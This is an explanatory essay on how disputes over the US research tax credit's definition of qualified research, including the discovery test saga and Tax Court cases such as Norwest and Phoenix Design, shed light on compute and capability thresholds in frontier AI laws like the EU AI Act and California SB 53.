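# What research tax credit disputes suggest about legal thresholds for frontier AI models

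## What is the research credit, and what does it share with laws on frontier AI?

The research credit is a US federal tax credit for companies that increase their spending on research. Congress created it in 1981, and its rules are in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code. The credit covers only "qualified research", which Congress and the Treasury Department defined using ideas such as uncertainty, experiment and reliance on science. Each year, therefore, tax agents and sometimes judges, most of whom are not engineers, must decide whether work on a car hood or server software qualifies.

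Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, give officials a similar task. These laws attach duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, to a technical category, such as models trained with more than a set amount of computation or models that can do certain things. Officials who do not build models must then decide whether a particular model belongs to that category.

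The comparison is useful because the research credit has been through forty-five years of audits, lawsuits and rewritten regulations, while the oldest AI law of this kind still in force has bound developers only since August 2025. It is limited because the two fields differ, and because a company fights to have its work meet the credit's definition, while an AI developer will often prefer that its model fall outside the law's.

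### What the credit is worth, and to whom

The economic case for the credit is that research benefits people other than the firm that pays for it, so a firm that counts only its own return will do too little research. The studies cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) typically estimate that society's return is two to four times the firm's. Congress set the first credit at 25 percent and scheduled it to expire after 1985. It then modified the credit many times and made it permanent only in 2015.

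A company can compute the credit in two ways. Under the regular method, it receives 20 percent of its qualified research expenses above a base amount. For an older firm, that base is the ratio of its research spending to its sales in 1984–1988, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. Under the alternative simplified method, the company receives 14 percent of its qualified expenses above half its average for the previous three years. Qualified expenses are wages, supplies, rented computers and a share of payments to outside researchers.

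Both headline rates overstate the credit as a share of research spending. Suppose a company spends $100 million on qualified research this year, averages $1 billion in sales, and has a fixed ratio of 3 percent. Its base would be $30 million, but the law requires a base of at least half of current spending. The base is therefore $50 million, and the credit is 20 percent of the other $50 million, or $10 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, nearly every firm on the regular method hits this minimum, so the credit is usually worth about 10 percent of a firm's qualified research spending.

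Suppose the same company uses the simplified method and averaged $80 million of qualified research over the previous three years. It receives a credit of $8.4 million, which is 14 percent of this year's spending above $40 million, half that average. But each extra dollar spent this year raises the threshold by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduces the credit by about 2.3 cents a year. After discounting those later reductions, the extra dollar earns roughly 8 cents of credit.

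Even at those rates, the credit costs the government a lot. The US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*, dated December 2025, put the cost at $36.5 billion in fiscal 2026 and $477 billion over the ten years to 2035. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax provisions for Congress, ranks the credit second among all corporate tax breaks.

Counting the claimants is harder because the dedicated tables on the credit from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, stop at tax year 2014. The IRS's *2021 Corporation Returns Line Item Estimates* (2024), which draws on a sample of returns, shows 32,628 corporations filing Form 6765, the form for the credit, for 2021, with a total credit of about $33.3 billion. The count leaves out S corporations, whose profits pass through to the owners' own tax returns. Wages made up roughly three quarters of the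 $555 billion of qualified expenses on those forms, which helps explain why so many disputes depend on how employees spent their working hours.

Large firms receive most of the credit's value. In 2013, the latest year for which the Congressional Research Service had a breakdown, corporations with at least $250 million in receipts made 14 percent of the claims and received 85 percent of the value. Most very small firms that do research don't claim the credit. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Tax credit for research activities, by industry, for companies with R&D expenditures*, only 18.8 percent of about 18,600 research-performing companies with one to nine employees had filed the form in 2023. The survey figure doesn't show why, but some of these firms may owe no income tax to set the credit against (though eligible start-ups can use it against payroll tax),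 and some may find the paperwork too costly for the size of the credit.

### The four-part test

Qualified research must meet four conditions, which tax practitioners call the four-part test. The Treasury regulation that sets them out, *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. In one of its examples, a food company wants to sell a finely shredded version of a product. Nobody sells a thin enough blade, and the material of the company's current blade breaks when machined thinner. The company tries various designs and materials until it has a blade that works. The regulation treats this as qualified research, and the example can illustrate most of the four conditions.

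Under the section 174 test, the spending must fall under section 174 of the tax code, the provision on deducting research costs. The wages of the engineers who design the blade pass, but the cost of advertising the new shreds does not.

The technological information test requires the company to seek information that would remove an uncertainty about the product, using methods that rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. This covers finding out whether a given alloy survives machining, but not how much shoppers would pay for finer shreds.

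The business component test requires the work to relate to a particular product, process, computer program, technique, formula or invention that the company sells, leases, licenses or uses in its own business. The new blade is a business component. Research that an engineer does out of general curiosity about metals, with no product or process in view, would not meet the test.

The process of experimentation test causes the most trouble. The company must evaluate one or more alternatives before it knows whether it can get the result, how to get it, or what the right design is. In one example in the regulation, a company needs to spread web traffic across several servers and decides, without testing anything else, to send each request to the next server in turn. It fails the test. In another, a company's traffic is too volatile for existing algorithms, so it designs several new ones and tests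 them systematically, which satisfies the test. At least 80 percent of the research on a component must be part of such a process, and the purpose must be better function, performance, reliability or quality. A manufacturer that paints sample widgets in several greens and surveys its customers gets no credit, because it compared the alternatives only as a matter of taste.

Both software companies may end up with programs that work equally well. They differ in what their engineers did not know at the start and what they tried before settling on an answer. Neither is visible in the finished product, so an auditor who arrives years later has to reconstruct both. In another of the regulation's examples, a company changes its paint and needs a new spray nozzle, and the maker of the spraying machine tells it which one to buy. Because the maker removed the uncertainty, the company's own tests of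 the nozzle are routine quality control. Real projects are much less tidy than these examples. Some engineers experiment, others follow a supplier's advice, and some do both in the same week.

Section 41 excludes some work outright, whatever its scientific merit. Research outside the United States earns no credit, for instance.

### From tax return to court of appeals

A dispute begins with the company's own judgement about which of its projects qualify. The company adds up the expenses and attaches Form 6765 to its tax return. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), the section of the form on individual business components becomes compulsory, subject to some guidance, for tax years that begin after 2025. A company can also claim a refund later on an amended return.

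The IRS may then audit the return. *Research Credit Audits*, by Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, reports that the agency has scrutinized these claims more closely in recent years, and Bloomberg Government's *IRS Keeps Focus on R&D Tax Credit Even as Agency Staff Shrinks* (2026) says the credit remains a priority despite heavy staff cuts. Both pieces are by tax advisers at the accounting firm KPMG, who have a business reason to warn clients about audits but also know them at first hand.

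If the auditor rejects part of the credit, the company can appeal to the IRS Independent Office of Appeals. Appeals officers are separate from the audit team, and they may settle for a percentage that reflects each side's chances in court. Most tax disputes end by agreement at some stage, so the published opinions cover the disputes that did not settle and are a poor sample of ordinary claims.

If the company and the IRS do not settle, the next step depends on whether the company has already paid the disputed tax. If it has not, the IRS sends a formal notice of deficiency, and the company normally has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, which it can do without paying first. The Tax Court has no juries, and its judges specialize in tax law, not in technical fields such as metallurgy or software. If the company has already paid, it files a claim for a refund. If the IRS refuses the claim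 or does not act on it for six months, the company can sue in a federal district court, where it may ask for a jury, or in the US Court of Federal Claims.

Appeals from the Tax Court and the district courts go to the regional courts of appeals, and appeals from the Court of Federal Claims go to the Federal Circuit. One regional court's ruling does not bind the others, and the Supreme Court takes very few tax cases, so the appeals courts in Chicago and New Orleans can read a phrase such as "process of experimentation" slightly differently. The Tax Court hears cases from the whole country and follows the precedent of whichever court of appeals would review the case.

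### What brings an AI law into play

Several AI laws use the amount of computation in a model's training as their trigger. They measure it in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication or addition, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand chips would take about four months. People can disagree about which operations to count. A law can also have a capability trigger, which depends on what the model can do, regardless of how much computation its training used.

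| Law | Trigger | Legal status in December 2026 | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | "High-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | The developer notifies; the European Commission decides, through its AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | The developer classifies itself; the state attorney general can sue |
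| New York RAISE Act | The same two figures as in California | Signed December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The developer registers; an office in the Department of Financial Services supervises; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Status as a large frontier developer, in a law similar to California's | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | State officials, with independent auditors from 2028 |
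| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | The Department of Commerce, which received developers' reports |

New York has already opened registration, as the trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Under the California and New York laws, as under the research credit, the company makes the first classification itself, and officials may question it later.

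Lawyers would call the 10^26 threshold a rule and "high-impact capabilities" a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made the distinction precise in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule fixes the content of the law before people act, while a standard leaves much of that content for a judge or official to supply afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to obey and enforce because each driver and judge has to work out anew what "excessive" means. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, and standards suit those that are rare or vary a great deal.

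If only frequency mattered, that argument would favor the opposite of what legislatures have done. The research credit draws more than 30,000 corporate claims a year, yet its core is a standard with a few numbers attached. The American AI laws in the table cover a small number of very large developers, and they start from a number. The variety of work each law covers probably explains much of this. Food machinery and server software have little in common that a number could measure, while frontier models all use training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The drawback is that the number may stop tracking what lawmakers care about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself,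 as well as for updating its value.

The EU AI Act combines a standard with a numerical threshold. The standard is whether a model poses systemic risk, and the threshold is a shortcut: a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet the standard. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The research credit also has a shortcut. Under the eCFR text, a US patent (other than a design patent) is conclusive evidence that the company discovered technological information meant to eliminate uncertainty. Unlike the EU presumption, the patent is evidence that the IRS cannot rebut, but it settles only part of the test, and the company must still show that it experimented.

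## Why did the Treasury need until 2004 to define qualified research?

The definition of qualified research that tax auditors now apply took effect in January 2004, seventeen years after Congress passed the statute behind it. In between, the Treasury and the IRS proposed one definition, made it final, suspended it after four weeks, proposed a replacement and then cut part of the replacement. Most of the argument was about whether research had to produce knowledge that was new to the industry or only new to the company. If a company experiments to find out how to do something that other firms in its industry already do, it learns something, but the public may gain very little.

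### The loose credit of 1981

When Congress created the credit, it borrowed the definition of research from the older section 174 deduction, where regulations from 1957 covered research "in the experimental or laboratory sense". In practice, this included most of the cost of developing or improving a product, process or formula. Congress excluded only research abroad, research in the social sciences and humanities, and research that somebody else funds. According to Shanahan's *Research tax credit regulations*, a 2001 article that criticizes the Treasury's later rules, Congress rejected narrower definitions that had appeared in earlier versions of the bill.

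Companies of all kinds claimed the new credit. In *Use and Effectiveness of the Research and Experimentation Tax Credit*, Finch (1984) presented early figures to a House subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress. The Treasury projected that 12,350 corporations had claimed about $858 million for the second half of 1981. They included drug makers and aerospace firms, but also fast food restaurants, home builders, stockbrokers and film producers.

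The GAO also asked 86 companies that had used the credit about its effect, and 30 said it had made no difference to their research. The GAO chose the companies by judgement, so the proportion can't be applied to all claimants. Still, a company has little reason to tell Congress's auditors that its own tax break is useless. A GAO summary of the testimony added that ambiguities in the rules on qualified research had caused administrative problems for the IRS.

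Shanahan recounts a worry at the 1984 hearings that companies might claim the credit for developing a "Chicken McNugget" or a "banana that tastes like an orange". Treasury officials wanted Congress to reserve the credit for "truly innovative research" and suggested requiring by statute that the research aim at "a significant technological improvement".

### What Congress wrote in 1986

In the Tax Reform Act of 1986, Congress narrowed the definition but did not use the Treasury's phrase. Research now had to have "the purpose of discovering information which is technological in nature", and substantially all of the work had to be part of a process of experimentation. Congress did not define "discovering". The word could mean that a company only had to learn something it did not know before, or that it had to seek something its whole field did not know.

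The conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the final bill, contained some support for each side. Most of its explanation distinguished science and engineering from other fields, such as economics and advertising. But a footnote on computer science added that research may qualify if its purpose is "to expand or refine existing principles of computer science". Lawyers for the IRS and for companies argued about that footnote for the next fifteen years.

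The Treasury did not propose a general definition of qualified research under the 1986 statute until December 1998, after a court had already decided what "discovering" meant. Its regulations of May 1989 mostly dealt with the credit as it had stood before 1986. At that time it was also still working on the definition of research for section 174, which it had proposed in 1983, proposed again in 1989 and 1993, and completed only in 1994.

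### Eight software projects at Norwest

The opinion was the U.S. Tax Court's *Norwest Corp., et al. v. Comm* (1998), usually cited as Norwest v. Commissioner. Norwest was a bank holding company that had built or modified a lot of software for its own use. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand reviewed 118 of the bank's software projects and concluded that 67 qualified for the credit. For the trial, the bank and the IRS picked eight of the 67 as a sample and agreed on a formula for applying the result to the other 59.

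Two computer science professors studied the eight projects. Drew McDermott of Yale, the bank's expert, concluded that all eight qualified, although he had doubts about the payroll project by the time of the trial. Randall Davis of MIT, an expert for the IRS, concluded that none did. Each also ranked the projects from most to least like research.

| Project | Spending, 1986–1991 | Rank by the bank's expert | Rank by the IRS's expert | Court's decision |
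|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Banking System | $12.3 million | 1 (tie) | 1 | Customer module qualified |
| Trust TU (trust accounts) | $3.6 million | 3 | 2 (tie) | No credit |
| General Ledger | $1.1 million | 4 (tie) | 7 (tie) | No credit |
| Success (equipment leasing) | $1.0 million | 1 (tie) | 2 (tie) | No credit |
| Money Transfer | $1.0 million | 4 (tie) | 4 (tie) | No credit |
| Cyborg Payroll | $0.6 million | 8 | 7 (tie) | No credit |
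| Trust Payment | $0.5 million | 4 (tie) | 4 (tie) | No credit |
| Debit Card | $0.5 million | 7 | 4 (tie) | No credit |

The two professors' rankings are similar, with the Strategic Banking System at the top and payroll at the bottom, so they largely agreed about the technical facts. They disagreed about where on the list research stops, which is a legal question. Judge Julian Jacobs used their technical findings but mostly discounted their conclusions about the credit, because they had applied their own definitions.

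The project that won was an attempt to organize a bank's records around each customer instead of each account. It was also the most expensive failure among the projects. Norwest and its two partners had spent an estimated $125 million on the system by 1993, and it never worked as they had hoped. The judge did not count the failure against the claim and allowed the credit for one part of the system, the customer module, because no existing system could handle that volume of data in that form.

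The judge sided with the IRS on the meaning of "discovering". A company had to seek knowledge that was new to its field, not just to the company. He relied partly on a dictionary that defined "discover" as learning something for the first time. He also reasoned that Congress had created the credit to improve the US economy, which gains little when one bank learns what other banks know. This requirement became known as the discovery test. Later in 1998, the federal appeals court in Chicago also applied a discovery requirement in a case about an office supply wholesaler called United Stationers.

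### The scientific experiment of December 1998

Five months after Norwest, the Treasury and the IRS put the discovery test into a proposed regulation. Under the proposal, research qualified only if the company sought knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" in the field (IRS, *Proposed Regs on Research Credit Issued*, 1998).

The same proposal defined the process of experimentation as four steps. The company had to form a hypothesis, design a scientific experiment to test it, run the experiment and record the results, and then refine or discard the hypothesis. IRS staff wanted one rule for every science, so they had consulted the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expected little extra paperwork because they thought anyone who really experiments already writes down the results. They suggested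 that programmers might do this in the comments in their source code.

Companies replied that industrial researchers often work without stating a hypothesis. An engineer may adjust a machine, see that it runs better and adjust it again. The companies also pointed out that the 1986 conference report had offered hypothesis testing as an illustration, which the IRS had turned into a requirement. In a letter that appears in Tax Notes' *Attorney Urges Treasury Not to Adopt Proposed Research Credit Regs*, a lawyer for small technology firms complained of a high bar and "subjective standards" under which no client could be certain of qualifying, even for work that had already passed IRS audits.

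When Congress extended the credit in 1999, its negotiators also urged the Treasury to reconsider its definition, particularly the "common knowledge" standard. But they described qualifying information as both new to the taxpayer and "not freely available to the general public", so both sides of the dispute could quote them.

### Final rules that lasted 28 days

The Treasury published final regulations, Treasury Decision (T.D.) 8930, on January 3, 2001, in the last weeks of the Clinton administration. The regulations kept the discovery test, and the IRS's accompanying explanation, *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2001), defended it by citing Norwest, United Stationers and the 1986 footnote. They made the four steps optional and added a narrower idea of uncertainty in their place. Under this idea, working out the best design was not experimentation if a company knew that it could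 make a product and knew by what method.

They also tried to make the discovery test easier to meet. They limited common knowledge to what skilled professionals would have found through a reasonable investigation before the research began. Another firm's trade secrets generally didn't count, so a company could earn the credit for independently working out what a rival had kept secret. A patent was conclusive proof that the company had met the test. A company that had recorded early on why it expected to go beyond common knowledge was presumed to be right unless the IRS could show otherwise.

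The objections continued, and the new Bush administration took them up within days. On January 31, the IRS's *Comments on Research Credit Regulations* (2001), or Notice 2001-19, announced a review of the whole regulation and postponed its effective date until the review was finished. Companies could still rely on the postponed rules in the meantime.

### Was the discovery test a good idea?

The economic case for it is serious. Wamsley (2001), in *Writer Sends Copy of Article on Final Research Credit Regs*, a letter to the IRS from a new law graduate, argued that a research subsidy works best when other people benefit from the research and the firm would not have done it unaided. When a company merely catches up with its field, others already have the knowledge, and the company would probably have done the work anyway because it could be fairly sure of success. A bank that needs a new payroll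 system will get one with or without a tax credit. The 30 companies that told the GAO the credit had made no difference are some evidence that this waste occurs.

The main objection to the test is about evidence. To pass, a company had to show that skilled people elsewhere could not reasonably have found the answer. Commentators called this having to "prove a negative". Much of the relevant information sits inside other firms. In Norwest, an industry expert for the IRS judged the bank's trust software by comparing its transaction volume with what State Street Bank and Bank of New York could handle. The court also had to consider whether Norwest's customer system was new, given that General Motors' finance company had one that went live in 1990, after Norwest had started installing its own in 1989. A software manager deciding in 1987 whether a project would earn the credit could not have known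 most of this.

IRS agents were no better able to judge what a whole field knew. Commentators warned that agents with little training in a field would treat similar companies differently, and officials responded by promising guidelines for particular industries. The presumption for companies with early paperwork did not solve the problem either, because it required the IRS, instead of the company, to find out what the whole field knew.

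Newness to a field is also only a rough guide to public benefit. An established method can do a lot of good when it first works in a new industry. Wamsley, who supported the test, wanted it to cover new uses of existing technology. On balance, the test had a sensible aim but depended on a fact that neither side could establish at reasonable cost.

The Treasury came close to calling the test unworkable when it dropped it in December 2001. The Treasury Department's press release, *Treasury Issues Research Credit Regulations*, described the requirement as "not found in the statute" and hard for both the IRS and taxpayers to apply. The full text, *Treasury Release on Research Credit Regulations* (2001), calls it the "single greatest source of controversy" between them. But in the same text, Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill said that dropping the test would make it easier for businesses to qualify,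 and he linked the change to growth and jobs. A new administration that wanted to be more generous to business would have had reason to drop even a workable test.

### From "readily discernible" to facts and circumstances

In December 2001, the IRS proposed a replacement, also titled *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*. Officials now read the 1986 footnote as just one clear example of technological research, though eleven months earlier they had used it to support a general rule. "Discovering information" now meant trying to remove uncertainty, which existed if the information available to the company did not settle whether it could make the product, how to make it or what the right design was. The company no longer had to look at the knowledge of its whole field. It could also qualify by evaluating a single alternative, and uncertainty about design alone was enough.

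With the discovery test gone, officials wanted another way to exclude routine work. They went back to a phrase in the 1986 conference report and proposed that work was not experimentation if its method and design were "readily discernible and applicable" at the start. Choosing a bolt from a published table of strengths would presumably not qualify under this rule.

*Comments on proposed regulations relating to the credit for increasing research activities* (2002), from the Tax Executives Institute, whose members run the tax departments of large companies, welcomed the end of the discovery test as a "laudable and bold change in course". Other commentators were concerned that the new phrase did not say to whom the answer must be discernible. If that person is an expert in the field, the phrase would in effect restore the discovery test. One commentator worried instead that almost any design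 cost might now qualify, since no designer is ever certain of the right design at the outset.

The Treasury published the final regulations, T.D. 9104, in the Federal Register (2004) on January 2, 2004. It dropped the "readily discernible" rule along with the discovery test. Instead, it required a company to identify the uncertainty, identify one or more alternatives that might remove it, and evaluate them, for instance by modeling, simulation or systematic trial and error. Officials responded to the worry about design costs by saying that uncertainty alone is not enough. A company that began unsure of the design and ended with a good one still has to show that it evaluated at least one alternative.

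How all this applies to a given project depends on the facts and circumstances. Officials said that the regulations gave no detailed guidance on particular situations. They thought guidance for individual industries might be appropriate and asked for comments on its form. So the Treasury began in 1998 with four fixed steps, which were close to a rule, and ended with a standard.

Part of the seventeen-year delay was ordinary, since the Treasury finished older projects before it reached the 1986 definition. The rest seems to have come from a question Congress left open. Congress wanted to stop paying for fast food recipes, but it never said whether the credit should reward research that is new to the firm or only research that is new to the world. The Treasury had to choose in each regulation, and each time many people could quote Congress against its choice.

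### Software for a company's own use

The rules for internal-use software took even longer. The 1986 statute excludes software that a company develops mainly for its own use, except where the Treasury provides otherwise by regulation. The conference report suggested exceptions for software that was innovative, involved significant economic risk to develop, and had no equivalent for sale. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Congress left the subject a "gray area", and the first proposed regulations, in 1997, did little more than repeat the conference report.

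Norwest had to meet these conditions as well as the four-part test, which made its case hard to win. The bank argued that a "substantial" improvement meant one of between 5 and 20 percent, but the judge declined to use any percentage and instead required a high degree of innovation. He also said the reasons for treating this kind of software worse than other research were "not readily apparent".

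Congress's idea of internal software was clear in 1986, when a bank's software mostly kept its books. The category became harder to apply once customers began to use the software themselves, because online banking both runs a bank's internal accounts and is the service the customer wants. In January 2001 the Treasury treated software for delivering a non-computer service, such as banking, as internal. It waived the extra conditions if the software gave customers a feature that no competitor offered, which again required a company to know what its competitors had. In December 2001 it proposed instead to treat software as not internal if a company sold, leased or licensed it for a separate price, and to presume that all other software was internal.

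The 2004 regulations contained no final rules on internal-use software. For years companies worked with several unfinished versions, and the IRS argued that anyone who used the software rules of January 2001 also had to accept the discovery test. It dropped that argument in a case against FedEx in 2009, more than seven years after the Treasury had abandoned the test. The IRS (2015) proposed new rules in January of that year and completed them in October 2016, thirty years after the statute. The final version limits the internal-use category to software for general and administrative functions, such as finance and human resources, and excludes software that lets customers deal with the company directly.

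### How much weight does the Treasury's reading carry now?

For most of this history, courts had to uphold a regulation that reasonably interpreted an ambiguous statute, under the Supreme Court's 1984 Chevron decision. The Court ended this in June 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Judges must now find the best reading of the statute themselves, though they may still give an agency's view some weight, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it has been. Older decisions that upheld particular regulations under Chevron remain binding precedent.

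A dispute between the IRS and Adrian Smith + Gordon Gill, a Chicago architecture firm, tested what this means for the research credit. The firm designs very tall buildings, including a tower in Saudi Arabia meant to exceed 1,000 meters. The IRS accepted that the firm's work met the four-part test but argued that its clients had funded the research, and the statute excludes funded research from the credit. Under the regulations, a client has funded research if the researcher gets paid whether or not the research succeeds, or keeps no substantial rights in the results. A researcher that keeps such rights but gets paid regardless can claim only the expenses that its client's payments did not cover.

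The firm's partners argued that this two-part rule is neither in the statute nor the best reading of it. They proposed a dictionary meaning, on which research is "funded" only if someone has set money apart for that purpose. Judge Weiler rejected the argument in the U.S. Tax Court's *Adrian D. Smith and Nancy W. Smith, et al. v. Commissioner* (June 16, 2026). He wrote that the word has wider meanings and gave the example of a spoiled child whose parents "fund" him. Federal courts had applied the two-part rule since the 1990s, and Loper Bright left those decisions standing. The Treasury's reading was also persuasive in its own right, because the Treasury had proposed the rule in 1983 and kept to it since 1989.

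The partners did better on the facts, because the court found that the firm had kept substantial rights in four of the six sample projects. The firm may therefore still earn a reduced credit on those four, even though the court also found that the partners would have been paid whether or not the research succeeded. *Tax Court Denies Taxpayers' Regulatory Challenge*, from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, predicts more litigation over such contracts and mentions a possible appeal to the federal appeals court in Chicago.

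The decision gives little indication of how a newer or less stable regulation would fare. The funded-research rule had decades of consistent use and a line of court decisions behind it. The discovery test would have lacked that support, since the Treasury adopted it in January 2001 and rejected it that December, relying on the same documents both times. A court applying Chevron might have accepted either version as reasonable, but Loper Bright would require it to pick one. The 2016 rules on internal-use software are probably more secure, because Congress expressly told the Treasury to make exceptions by regulation.

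These disputes support some predictions about agencies that must define AI terms by rule, though all of them are inferences from tax law. The fight over the discovery test suggests that people will object to a definition that compares a model with the rest of the field, such as one based on the most advanced models, on the grounds that no single developer or official knows what the whole field has. The thirty years spent on internal-use software suggest that a category based on how people use a technology today can become outdated before the agency has finished defining it, and AI products change much faster than banking software did. Smith suggests that a US federal agency with a new AI definition will have a harder time in court than the Treasury had, because it will have no old precedents to rely on. The agency would be safer if Congress expressly gave it the power to define the term and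 it then kept to one definition. This last prediction applies only to federal rules, because Loper Bright does not govern how state courts read state laws such as California's and New York's, or how European courts read the EU AI Act.

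## How do judges decide whether work was experimentation?

Judges apply the 2004 regulations to work that few of them could do themselves, so they ask what the company could have known when it started, what its employees did to find out the rest, and whether they worked methodically, rather than whether the work was good science. Judges can answer these questions from emails, test data and witnesses, as they would in a dispute over a contract or an accident. The company has to prove its answers.

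Taxpayers rarely have difficulty meeting the technological information test, because most of the work plainly relies on engineering or biology. The parties argue mostly about uncertainty, which both the section 174 test and the process of experimentation test require, and about the experimentation itself.

### What could the company have known?

Courts call the uncertainty test objective because it depends on the information available to the company. An engineer's sincere doubt does not count if the answer was already in the company's files or a supplier's proposal.

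In *Union Carbide Corp., et al. v. Comm* (2009), the U.S. Tax Court found that some projects were experimentation and others were not. The chemical company sought credits for 106 projects at its plants in 1994 and 1995, and the two sides agreed to go to trial on five of the largest, all in Hahnville, Louisiana. In one project, the company replaced furnace burner parts that had four holes with parts that had one hole, to stop them clogging. Employees testified that they had hoped the change would help but had not been certain it would. However, the company had already used the one-hole design on other furnaces at the same plant for 18 years. Union Carbide conceded the project before Judge Joseph Goeke ruled, and he found that there had been no uncertainty.

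Another project tested UOP GA-155, a chemical meant to reduce deposits in a processing column. The supplier, UOP, had developed the chemical, studied Union Carbide's process and recommended how to inject it, but Union Carbide wanted to check for itself. The judge held that a company "may not turn its back on the available information" to create uncertainty.

A judge may find that a company was uncertain about a product even if the supplier had said it worked. Amoco offered Union Carbide a treatment to reduce coke, a crust of carbon that forms inside furnaces used to break up hydrocarbons. The IRS argued that Amoco had already described the treatment as a success in two commercial plants. The judge noticed that Amoco was treating Union Carbide's furnace for free, which suggested that the treatment was not yet an established product. He could draw that inference without knowing any chemistry,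 and he found that Union Carbide had been uncertain.

Information from the company's own past can also remove uncertainty. In a 2019 case, the flour company Siemer Milling claimed it had been uncertain whether a machine could run at more than 3,600 revolutions per minute, but it had already run the machine at 5,000. There may be no uncertainty even when the company has yet to work out the answer. In *Leon Max v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2021), the U.S. Tax Court found no uncertainty where a fashion designer's company may not have known the right design but already had the information to determine it.

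The decision in the U.S. Tax Court's *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026) depended on when the uncertainty existed. The George family, which owns one of the largest U.S. poultry producers, claimed about $4.5 million of credits for trials on its chickens between 2012 and 2014. In one trial, the company tried to control a gut parasite with the vaccine HatchPak, followed by the antibiotic Tylan to limit the vaccine's side effects. In 2012 the treated chickens gained an average of 0.1 pound more than earlier flocks. The company repeated the treatment in 2013, and the chickens did worse than before.

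Judge Travis Greaves allowed the credit for 2012 and denied it for 2013. He reasoned that the company had its answer from the 2012 results, and that a failure later in 2013 could not create uncertainty at the start of that year. The head of the chicken-raising operation and the main veterinarian both testified that they expected the treatment to keep working. The company did not argue that it was studying a new question in 2013, such as whether the parasite had become resistant.

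A scientist might have been less satisfied with the 2012 results. The company had compared the treated chickens with earlier flocks on the same farms, so better weather or healthier chicks could have caused some of the gain. Researchers repeat trials to rule out such explanations, and here the second trial had the opposite result. The judge also used the managers' beliefs as evidence in a test that is supposed to ignore belief. Still, their testimony was good evidence that people who knew the farms well thought the data had settled the matter.

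The objective test depends on the information available to one company, so an experienced firm can find it harder to pass than a novice. Judge Greaves noted that an engineering firm's engineers had years of experience with hospital systems before finding that they had faced no real uncertainty about the overall design of a new hospital. The abandoned discovery test avoided this problem because it judged all companies in a field against the same body of knowledge, but the objective test is much easier to apply.

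### When is engineering an investigation?

A company that was uncertain must also show that it investigated. The U.S. Tax Court's *Mark Betz and Christine Betz v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023), about a designer of air pollution control systems, helped to define what counts as investigation. A meeting or an email that asks for missing specifications can count, but a basic calculation on data the company already has does not, even if nobody has done it yet. For example, engineers who know the airflow and the formula only need to calculate the size of the duct.

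Judge Greaves of the U.S. Tax Court applied this distinction in *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024). Phoenix designs heating, electrical, plumbing and fire-protection systems for hospitals and laboratories. It claimed about $560,000 of credits for more than 200 projects, and the two sides chose three as a sample: the renovation and extension of a hospital's psychiatric unit, a new hospital in Oxford, Mississippi, and a science building at Vanderbilt University. Phoenix's employees had recorded nearly 30,000 hours on the three projects, but the judge ruled that none of them qualified.

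Phoenix argued that it was uncertain about the design of each building's systems until construction ended, because it might have to revise them. The judge replied that neither the chance of a later change nor an open question about one part makes the basic design uncertain. For example, the Oxford hospital wanted an operating room where staff could move the table, so Phoenix had to arrange the air vents to keep the air sterile around several positions. But Phoenix did not explain how the vents affected other parts of the design, such as the equipment that brought electricity into the hospital.

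The firm also described a six-stage design process, a bit like the scientific method, in which engineers went back to earlier stages when they met a problem. The judge wanted to know what the employees had done, and their time records did not match the description. One engineer had recorded time in the design development stage as "finishing up construction documents", though construction documents were supposed to be a different stage.

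The judge often found that particular decisions had been made by someone other than Phoenix or by calculation. The Oxford hospital chose its own chiller. An architect decided where to put the psychiatric unit's air handling equipment, partly for appearance. At Vanderbilt, electrical engineers estimated the building's power needs by entering its floor area into software, then raised the figure after a "study" of other laboratories on campus. The judge accepted that the study might have been scientific, but Phoenix had not explained what it involved.

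Some of the Vanderbilt work looks much more like experimentation. Phoenix had to connect the building to a tunnel carrying steam at more than 400 degrees. The ground around the new pipe was about 50 degrees, and the pipe could rupture if the engineers did not allow for its expansion. They drafted a design, used software to find where the stress was too high, added bends and flexible sections, and repeated the simulation until it showed no ruptures. They were simulating several alternatives, and the regulations mention simulation as one way to experiment.

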